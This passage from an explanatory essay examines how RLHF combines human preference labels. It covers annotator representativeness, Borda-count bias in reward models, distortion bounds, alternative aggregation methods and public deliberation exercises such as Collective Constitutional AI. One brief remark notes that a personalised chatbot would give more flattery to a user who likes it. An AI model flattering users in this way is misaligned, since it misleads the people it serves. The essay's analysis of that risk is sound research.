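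Even with the best model for the American sample, most people preferred something else. When people saw that model's reply beside three others, they rated it highest at most 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. That share would have been no higher against all 20 rivals at once. A representative group can pick the most widely liked model, but that model still won't suit everybody.

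The regional results suggest that rankings depend a lot on the choice of population. One of the Mistral models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one of the Llama models ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from only 100 people were unstable. The models are also old, and the researchers had asked them to keep their replies to about 50 words. "Welfare" in this experiment means people's ratings, so the results don't measure whether the chosen model improved anyone's life.

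### Answers that nobody gets to choose

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Suppose both answers to the daughter explain how to watch her father's account in secret, and one is friendlier. Many people might think she should talk to her father first or, with his agreement, ask his bank for help. Even a perfectly representative pool would tell the developer only which tone people prefer.

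In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that this problem is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice. The researchers selected three of the answers to express contrasting values or a balance between them, and the fourth was a standard reply from a Llama model.

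The researchers focused on two contrasts that explain much of the variation in surveys of values around the world: traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security ("survival" values) versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely on both, with most people near the middle. Given the same requests in English, 21 leading models all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

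That figure probably exaggerates the gap. Each person's position on a contrast rested on roughly seven choices, while a model's position was averaged over all the relevant requests. With so few choices, chance alone would make people look more varied than they are. But chance wouldn't make all 21 models lean the same way when most people were near the middle.

Wightman and colleagues also found this lean in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models' stated opinions were generally closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was 0.04 better for people who felt most comfortable on their household's income than for those struggling most.

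A lean in the models becomes a problem for annotation because developers usually generate the answers that annotators compare by running a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues did this for their everyday requests, an average across the models of only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent contained at least one that expressed survival values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

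The researchers then tested whether the range of answers limits what a model can learn. They took the requests from PRISM and had an AI judge always choose the answer that better fitted a particular value, such as tradition. When the judge chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, fine-tuning hardly moved a model towards that value, and the tuned model beat the untuned one only about half the time. When the judge chose between deliberately varied answers written by one model, the tuned model won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same judge labelled both sets, so the difference came from the answers.

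Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour and explained 44 per cent of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers avoid calling this subset representative because they did not also match it on education and region, which they had done for their survey.

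Varied answers let annotators express much more, but the developer still decides which answers they choose between. An instruction to show diverse values might produce a religious answer and a secular one that both tell the daughter to read her father's bank statements in secret, leaving no option for annotators who think she shouldn't.

### What a perfect sample would leave alone

A representative pool gives a developer a more accurate count of the opinions people already hold. Without one, a company could mistake the views of young, liberal crowdworkers for the public's, and get the majority view wrong on a question that divides people by age. But a representative pool does not make those opinions better informed. Suppose the father's bank won't refund stolen money once a relative has used the customer's password, and hardly anyone knows this. If people knew, 80 per cent might call the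 answer harmful instead of 55. A representative pool of 1,000 would still produce a figure of about 55 per cent, and expanding it to a million would only make that estimate more precise.

The same is true of preferences that people formed under unfair conditions. Some older people have had relatives manage their affairs for so long that they no longer expect anyone to ask their permission, and they may see nothing wrong with the answer. A pool that matches the census will include such adaptive preferences about as often as they occur in society. Weighting can amplify them, because each older annotator's label in the pool of 1,000 counts four times as much as a younger one's, regardless of how the preference was formed.

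Making the pool representative doesn't give annotators a share of the profits from their work. Kirk and colleagues say that participation "remains thin" because the people who supply feedback rarely share in those profits.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible if labels are treated as evidence, because a few thousand carefully recruited people, given a wide enough choice of answers, can show roughly what millions would prefer. The premise is much weaker as a basis for authority, because a sample can't have more right to decide than the population it represents. A poll of the whole country might show that most people would let a daughter secretly check her father's bank account. A developer could reasonably consider that when deciding what the model should say, but the father never agreed to let the public decide who may read his statements.

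## What is kept and lost when labels are combined

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a eulogy for his father, who drank heavily for most of his life. Answer x leaves the drinking out, answer y mentions it in one kind sentence, and answer z describes what it did to the family. The company that makes the chatbot has a fair pool of annotators who all label sincerely, but they disagree. Sixty per cent think the drinking shouldn't be discussed at a funeral and rank the answers x, y, z from best to worst. The other 40 per cent dislike a eulogy that hides the truth but want any mention of the drinking to be brief, so they rank the answers y, z, x.

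The company has to combine these labels into one training signal. The fifth premise of the argument for authority is that this step preserves whatever made the separate labels authoritative. If their authority comes from majority support, x should win, since it beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, but standard training would favour y.

### Why the compromise wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on different people's labels ranks answers by Borda count if the training data doesn't show who gave each label. This voting rule scores each answer by its average share of wins against the other answers.

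| Answer | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Answer y loses to x, but its unanimous win over z more than makes up for that. The reward model can't represent both results accurately because it gives each answer only one score. Training adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. Y's score ends up about 0.31 above x's, so the model predicts that y beats x in 58 per cent of comparisons, when it actually wins 40 per cent. Tuning then amplifies the error. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the odds of the chatbot giving y rather than x would rise 21-fold at the exact optimum.

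The theorem assumes unlimited labels, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, real reward models learn from sparse comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, so they only approximate Borda count.

If the company dropped z, x would win by 60 to 40, although nobody had changed their mind and nobody ranks z first. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that an answer's score also depends on how often each rival appears in the data. If the company draws the answers for comparison at random, y wins if z makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and x wins if it makes up less. Shirali and colleagues also estimated how much different groups of Americans liked each option in 1,519 survey questions.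 Changing how often the options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Most rankings were stable, but a developer who never checks how often each answer appears could decide a close question by accident.

Many people would still call y the right eulogy. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank x last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as typical of Borda count, which favours consensus options and plays down sharp disagreement. But a compromise can also win when hardly anyone strongly prefers it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win, beating each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, although long or short ones would give people more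 satisfaction on average.

Majority rule is the obvious alternative, and the case for it is strong when there are only two answers. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets one extra vote break a tie. With three answers, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank the answers x, y, z, a third y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the pool grows. Real disagreements are often more orderly. The eulogies differ mainly in candour, and if everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal amount of it, no cycle can arise.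 A developer could then follow the majority, but would have to replace the standard reward model.

The choice of rule also affects whether annotators report their true preferences. Under Borda count, the 60 per cent could make x win by falsely ranking y last.

### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that leaving out the grant raises the welfare of 60 per cent of students by 2 points, because the answer is shorter, and lowers the welfare of the other 40 per cent by 10 points. Average welfare changes by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8 points.

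If each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own gain or loss, those who gain 2 points pick the shorter answer 88 per cent of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never pick it. So the shorter answer wins about 52.8 per cent of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave out the grant.

The labels hardly reflect how much students lose. If the 40 per cent lost only 2 points each, the shorter answer would win 57.6 per cent of comparisons. If they lost 1,000 each, it would still win 52.8 per cent, because a student who already rejects an answer every time can't reject it more often.

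Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. In a second population, where every student gains 0.11 points from the shorter answer, that answer would also win 52.8 per cent of comparisons, but would raise average welfare. If each student gives one anonymous label, the two populations produce the same data, so no training method can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average welfare, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to a wide class of models of how people choose.

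A developer could learn more by recording which labels came from the same person. If every student compared the answers twice, choosing independently each time, 47 per cent of the first population would pick the shorter answer both times, compared with 28 per cent of the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much people differ and to partly correct the training.

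People can disagree about whether a fair rule should count intensity at all. Elections count votes equally, however strongly each voter feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up points also assumes that one student's 10 and another's 2 are on the same scale. These objections are weaker in the grant case, where some students may miss the chance to go to college so that others can read a shorter answer.

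### How much welfare the labels can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this loss of information can be. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a constant k. The larger k is, the more reliably people pick the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited labels.

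The grant case fits this framework if each student's worse answer counts as 0, a difference of 10 points counts as 1, and k is 10. The shorter answer then has an average utility of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the longer one 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. A developer who follows the labels picks the shorter answer, which gives less than a third of the welfare the longer one would, a ratio of 3.3.

Some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

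(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10. Their proof uses a population that hides its best answer. Suppose 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the ordinary answers and nothing from the special one. With k at 5, the labels split evenly on every pair. The special answer gives about two and a half times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

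Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this bound. Standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about k when k is large, twice the minimum, even with no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the model can hardly ever give, because the reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers the model can give.

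These guarantees are for the worst case, so they don't show how much welfare a typical chatbot loses. They also cover one prompt at a time and take average utility as the goal. A method with the best possible guarantee can still fail particular people. With only two answers to choose from, Nash learning also follows the 52.8 per cent and leaves out the grant, and for the eulogy it would choose x.

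### When a majority is good evidence

The intensity of annotators' preferences matters less if their labels are evidence about a fact. Suppose they compare two answers about whether it is safe to take two common medicines together, and only one answer is correct. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each judge is more likely than not to be right, and their judgments are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each of 101 annotators is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 annotators the figure is 99.9 per cent, so a large group of mediocre judges can be more reliable than one fairly good judge.

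But if each of the 101 annotators is right only 45 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority that is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Annotators who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence and shared ways of seeing a problem push votes in the same direction. Annotators read the same instructions and the same two answers, and many have heard the same myths about medicine.

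Suppose a popular myth affects one question in five. Each annotator has a 25 per cent chance of being right on those questions and a 62.5 per cent chance on the rest, which still averages 55 per cent. But the majority in a large pool will be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the myths, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time whether the pool has 101 people or a million. The theorem doesn't apply to the myth questions taken separately either, because the annotators may well be independent on them but aren't competent. The encyclopedia entry calls this a fundamental tension between the theorem's two conditions.

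A developer should therefore pay for annotators with different sources of knowledge before paying for more of the same kind. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. It does not show that 60 per cent of a pool is likely to be right about a eulogy, unless there is some standard of a good eulogy that people can recognise more often than not.

### Other ways to combine labels

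Researchers have proposed several replacements for a single reward model trained on pooled labels. The proposals differ in whose views they count, so they would lead to different eulogies.

| Method | Whose view counts most | Likely eulogy |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the worst-off group | The group the model serves worst | y, if everyone's scores run from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first |
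| Jury learning | The people the developer puts on the jury | Depends on who has the seats |
| Predicting distributions | Depends on what the developer does with the prediction | None until the developer picks a rule |
| Personalisation | The user | Whichever the son would prefer |
| Weighting by reliability | Annotators who tend to agree with the consensus | x |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm meant to protect the worst-off group. It sorts the labels into groups that reflect similar preferences, trains a reward model for each, and tunes the language model to raise whichever group's score is lowest. The paper also proves that a single reward model fits a group worse the more that group's preferences differ from other people's and the smaller the group's share of the data. In a test with film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and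 a minority about brevity. A model tuned on one pooled reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length.

In the grant case, this approach is appealing because it protects the students with the most at stake. But someone has to decide what counts as a group, and a tiny group with unusual demands could control the model. The protection may also weaken when a minority needs it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that models trained this way served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank.

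A more basic difficulty is comparing how well off different groups are. A developer can add the same number to all of one group's scores without changing any predicted choice. Suppose the well-off students score the shorter answer 2 and the longer one 0, while the others score them 0 and 10. If the developer adds 20 to the well-off group's scores, the other group is worst off under either answer, and the longer answer wins. If the developer adds 20 to the other group's scores instead, the shorter answer wins, and no label could show which version is right.

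Shirali and colleagues used this fact to prove a limit on all such methods. If a ranking must stay the same whatever constant is added to each group's scores, the comparison between two answers can depend only on how much each group gains or loses from switching between them. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores meet this requirement, and the plain average is the only one that counts everybody equally. A developer therefore can't protect the worst-off group using comparisons alone, though the proof doesn't show that this aim is wrong. It could fix the scale by setting everyone's last choice to 0, or use other evidence about who is badly off, but it would have to justify that decision with something other than the labels.

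Averaging is also difficult, because anonymous labels don't reveal the average. Shirali and colleagues found that a developer can recover it by getting one label on each pair from every type of person and training only on pairs where all the types agree. Suppose the two types of student were equally common. The odds that both pick the shorter answer rather than both picking the longer one are exp(2) × exp(−10) = exp(−8). The exponent is the sum of the gain and the loss, so the unanimous labels correctly favour the longer answer. But the two types would disagree about 88 per cent of the time, and the developer would have to discard those labels.

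Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of people, any method that reliably finds the policy with the best average score without a reward model, as DPO tries to do, must discard disagreements. This is a serious loss, given that Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more by training on every rating than by training only on the majority's. A developer can keep the disagreements by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores, but this costs more and requires knowing who belongs to which type.

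Jury learning makes developers choose explicitly whose ratings to combine. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the verdict changed for 14 per cent of comments.

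Gordon and colleagues thereby let the developer decide whose labels count, instead of leaving it to who happened to be recruited, and outsiders can inspect and criticise that decision. But the developer could choose the jury based on the verdicts it expects. The jurors also never see the comment, so they can't object if the system predicts their votes wrongly.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies a similar idea to chatbots: a jury of personal reward models ranks several candidate answers and then votes. Using simulated annotators with the values of different centuries, Freedman shows that both the jury's make-up and the voting rule can substantially change the result. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because language models often write several near-copies of one answer, and simpler rules would split the vote among them.

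A developer can also postpone the choice by training a model to predict the whole spread of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels made this mistake 25 per cent of the time. One version of their model made it 32 per cent of the time when answers were ranked by average predicted score, but only 13 per cent when they were ranked by the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted spread. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed the same.

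The prediction keeps information that a single score would hide, including how much people disagree about an answer. However, ranking by the bottom 1 per cent means that the harshest judgments determine the ranking. That is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but it could also prevent a chatbot from writing satire because a few people hate it.

Personalisation removes much of the need to combine labels, since each user can get a different answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for it partly because disagreements accumulate, so that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If 70 per cent of people hold the majority view on each and the three are independent, only about a third of people are in the majority on all of them.

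*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a model that can vary its answers by group rather than by individual. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. Under the same assumptions about how people choose, every group gets the welfare guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

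Coffee is an easy case because a person's choice affects nobody else. The eulogy is nearly as easy, since the son knows his family and has to read the words aloud. But when a daughter asks how to secretly monitor her father's bank account, a personalised chatbot would follow her preferences and ignore his. A user who likes flattery would get more of it. Personalisation therefore assumes that the answer is the user's own business and that the user's preferences are a good enough guide to it.

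Weighting by reliability makes the opposite assumption, that annotators are all trying to report the same thing and some do it more accurately. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Its method alternates between estimating those preferences from the labels and estimating how often each annotator gets them right. It then gives less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. On its measure of agreement, a three-to-two split among five equally reliable annotators scores 0.03, while unanimity scores 1.

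This method works well for careless clicking or a question about medicines, but badly for the eulogy. If 40 per cent of annotators consistently value candour and 60 per cent value discretion, it tends to treat the majority's taste as the truth and the minority as poor judges of it. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference is only a statistical device and need not be a single correct answer, but the calculation penalises the minority either way.

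### Why none of these rules is neutral

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable requirements at once. One is that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third, a requirement Borda count violates in the eulogy case. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cautions that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, where developers fit continuous scores, but concludes that every way of combining different people's preferences involves value judgments.

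The eulogy supports that conclusion without any theorem. The same sincere labels give x under majority rule and y under Borda count, so the choice between them has to rest on something besides the labels. A developer who keeps the standard method also makes a choice, even without knowing about Borda count. The seemingly impartial rule of counting each label once gives the most influence to the annotators who label the most, which matters when a few people supply most of the data, as in Anthropic's 2022 project.

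The developer can give good reasons for its choice of rule. If labels are evidence about a fact, the best rule is the one that most often gives the correct answer, and the developer can test that against known answers. If annotators are meant to have authority, the rule isn't judged by accuracy, and both they and the developer need to know beforehand how their votes will count. A developer that promised to follow the majority would break its promise by running standard training on the eulogy labels. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule "inherently a social and policy question". The developer could ask the annotators to vote on the rule, but someone would first have to decide how to count that vote.

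## Whether public deliberation can supply the authority that labels lack

Deliberative feedback consists of judgments that people give after they have received information, discussed the question and exchanged reasons. For example, a developer could bring several hundred people together to consider whether a chatbot should help a daughter secretly watch her father's bank account. They would get the facts, question a fraud investigator and argue with one another before giving their judgments. Annotators judge the same question without discussing it. Nobody tells them that the bank may refuse to refund stolen money once a relative has used the password, and they don't hear from parents whose children took over their finances without asking.

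*Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* describes deliberation as collective sense-making, in which participants can question claims, ask for reasons and revise interpretations together. They can also challenge how the organisers framed the question. Surveys and votes don't allow this, because they only record or count what people already think, and a larger annotator pool only measures those opinions more precisely. In a discussion, someone could point out that both of the chatbot's answers involve reading the father's statements behind his back, and ask for a third answer.

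Supporters of deliberation hope it will give people better-informed judgments and a fair way of reaching a decision. Better information would make people's judgments stronger evidence. But the sixth premise of the argument for labels is that the result gives developers a reason to follow it even when they disagree, and a fair procedure matters more than better information for supporting that premise.

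### Five attempts to consult the public

Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first language model, to the researchers' knowledge, to be tuned on collective public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the public's views with the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave.

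Google DeepMind ran two of the others. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held discussions with members of four historically marginalised American communities. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas machine. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the most recent, a November 2025 poll on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf).

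| Exercise | Who took part | Did they deliberate? | What they produced | Who turned it into training | Promise to follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | No, they wrote statements and voted on other people's | Widely supported statements containing 95 ideas | Researchers, who trained an experimental model | None described |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, each ranked answers alone | Rankings, reasons and scoring criteria | OpenAI staff, who revised the Model Spec | None, and OpenAI set some proposals aside |
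| STELA | 44 people from four US communities | Yes, in eight moderated video groups | Comments that researchers turned into 38 rules | Nobody | None described |
| Habermas machine | 5,734 people | Partly, in writing and through the mediator | Group statements on social and political issues | Nobody, since the topics weren't chatbots' behaviour | None |
| AI agents poll | 503 people in the US and India | Yes, in small groups and sessions with experts | Survey answers | Left to the companies | None described |

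Participants had no discussion in the two exercises that changed a model or its rules. Three other exercises involved some discussion, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody used their results to train a chatbot.

### From public statements to a model's rules

Participants in the Anthropic exercise saw a list of statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and clicked agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers had written 21 statements to start the list, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more, and moderation left 275. Moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, but also proposals such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model could not do so.

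Software then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

The cut-off was about 0.723. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other would score 0.765 and get in, while one with 75 per cent support in both groups would score 0.56 and fail. Because the score is the product of the two shares, and neither share can exceed 1, a statement needs at least about 72.3 per cent support in each group. The process therefore demands much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it involves a kind of majority rule.

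This protects minorities that are large enough to form one of the groups, but it also excludes any proposal that divides the public 55 to 45. A rule about secretly monitoring a parent's bank account would be left out, whichever side had the majority. The developer or the model would then have to settle the question, even though who has authority matters most when a question is disputed. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95.

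To train the model, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's constitution. The two documents shared about half of their concepts, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's model showed less social bias than the second model in all nine categories tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

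Coyne suggests that in this arrangement the AI extends the judgments of a representative body rather than those of the designers. This fairly describes the final step, but the researchers had already chosen the opening statements, the moderation policy and the cut-off. They acknowledge that these decisions were subjective, and suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce "a more reflective public voice".

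OpenAI's participants each ranked four answers per prompt, for between five and 20 prompts, and explained their choices. The company then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This agreement is weaker support for the Spec because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Participants and the model disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

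Staff and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The only deliberation therefore took place inside the company. OpenAI explains that people ranking single answers had no reason to consider wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, and also to tell participants about those risks and ask them again. The company did not show participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted.

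### What people did when they could talk

STELA's groups had four to six members each and met for 90 minutes. Before meeting, members rated sample conversations for appropriateness. A moderator then led a discussion of each one, and members rated it again. In one sample, a chatbot tells an applicant from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work as a software engineer disqualify them from a scholarship for the underprivileged. One participant worried that a careless answer like this could put someone off higher education. In another group, a participant said a chatbot's account of unequal internet access overlooked how states "don't provide the same services to black schools".

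A click on "inappropriate" would have recorded none of this. Ten of the 38 resulting rules concerned impartiality, while none of the published rules for Claude or Llama 2 did. But Bergman and colleagues say the process was not "fully deliberative" because nobody asked the groups to reach a decision. The researchers wrote the rules from their notes, and four outside experts then checked the rules against what participants had said.

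The Habermas machine does produce a joint result. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the winning statements. The members then rank these and criticise the one they like best, which the system revises. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

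Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. But the groups were not deciding how an AI should behave, and their members never spoke to one another. The system also depends on a kind of reward model, which predicts rankings and was trained on earlier participants' choices. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that the system may misinterpret people who don't write in standard English. Members can partly correct such errors by voting on the actual statements, but they can vote only on those the system selects.

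The AI agents poll came closest to a full public discussion of how AI should behave. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, and participants discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), such consultation helps companies understand what people expect. Meta, one of six companies involved, doesn't say that any of them must act on the findings.

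Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had worked with Meta on earlier forums, including one with 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. That poll concerned what legislators should require rather than how a chatbot should answer.

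### Authority from a lottery

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislatures with panels of randomly chosen citizens, with each panel responsible for a single policy area. Members would serve for a few years and hear from experts before deciding. Guerrero argues that voters know too little about most policies to hold politicians to account, which lets wealthy interests capture those politicians. Members chosen by lottery owe nothing to donors and resemble the public more closely than politicians do. A lottery also gives everyone an equal chance of holding power.

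Much of this would apply to a panel on chatbots. An AI company could not win over the members in advance, and they would have time to learn how bank refunds work. But the company could still influence the panel by choosing its questions and experts, so Guerrero's argument holds only if someone else sets the agenda.

A fair lottery also can't create a right to decide where none existed. If three neighbours draw lots to choose the colour of a fourth neighbour's house, the winner has no authority over the owner. Guerrero can take for granted that a state may make laws and ask only who should make them. A company's panel starts with no such right, so its authority over the company would have to come from the company's consent or from a law requiring the company to obey.

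### Authority from a procedure that tends to be right

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that a democratic decision can bind people without their consent, even if they think it mistaken, provided that the procedure tends to do better than chance and that the claim that it does so is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. His model is the jury trial. A jailer who privately believes a prisoner innocent still has a duty to carry out the sentence, but would have no such duty if the jury had tossed a coin.

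Estlund also argues that being right doesn't by itself give experts the authority to rule, because reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. A company's ethicists might therefore have the best view of how adult children should treat their parents but no authority to impose it.

Deliberation suits this theory because discussion can give a group a better chance of being right. Organisers can check this for matters of fact by testing, for example, whether participants know the refund rules better afterwards. They can't run the same check on how to balance a father's privacy against his safety, because nobody has established the right answer. Estlund requires only a modest tendency to do better than chance, but even that won't be obvious to someone who doubts that discussion improves moral judgment at all.

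The theory must also explain why a company should accept a panel's decisions if it never agreed to. Estlund argues that people can be bound as if they had consented when refusing to consent would have been wrong. It would be wrong to refuse to obey courts, because everyone needs them. A company with hundreds of millions of users might similarly be wrong to reject all outside control over answers that put third parties at risk. It's much harder to argue that a company would be wrong to keep control of its chatbot's sense of humour. On this view, a panel could have authority over a company without its agreement, but only on matters serious enough to need a public decision, and only if the panel were a better way to make that decision than the alternatives.

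### Whether AI needs democratic approval

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich argues that calls for wider participation rest on weak grounds because they don't respond to a genuine demand for democratic legitimacy. Himmelreich adds that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and uses up time and money, which can create injustice, and would instead make the public bodies that govern technology more democratic.

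The example of the father's bank account partly supports this objection. Legislatures and courts already have authority over who may use someone else's password, and a company's panel can't change the law. But the law leaves many details open, such as whether the chatbot suggests talking to the father first or mentions safer ways to protect him. No parliament will vote on those details, so employees currently decide them. A panel would mostly take decisions from a product team rather than from elected representatives.

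Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov objected on different grounds in 2025, arguing that the procedures behind current proposals, including RLHF and constitutional AI, are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) reply in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that this misunderstands what the techniques are for. Both techniques put norms into a model regardless of who chose them, so a developer could use either to carry out the decisions of experts or of the public.

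The reply is only partly right, because a technique can also change the decision, as when standard training produced a result that went against the majority's preference on the eulogy. A panel would therefore have to choose the technique too, or at least check the finished model.

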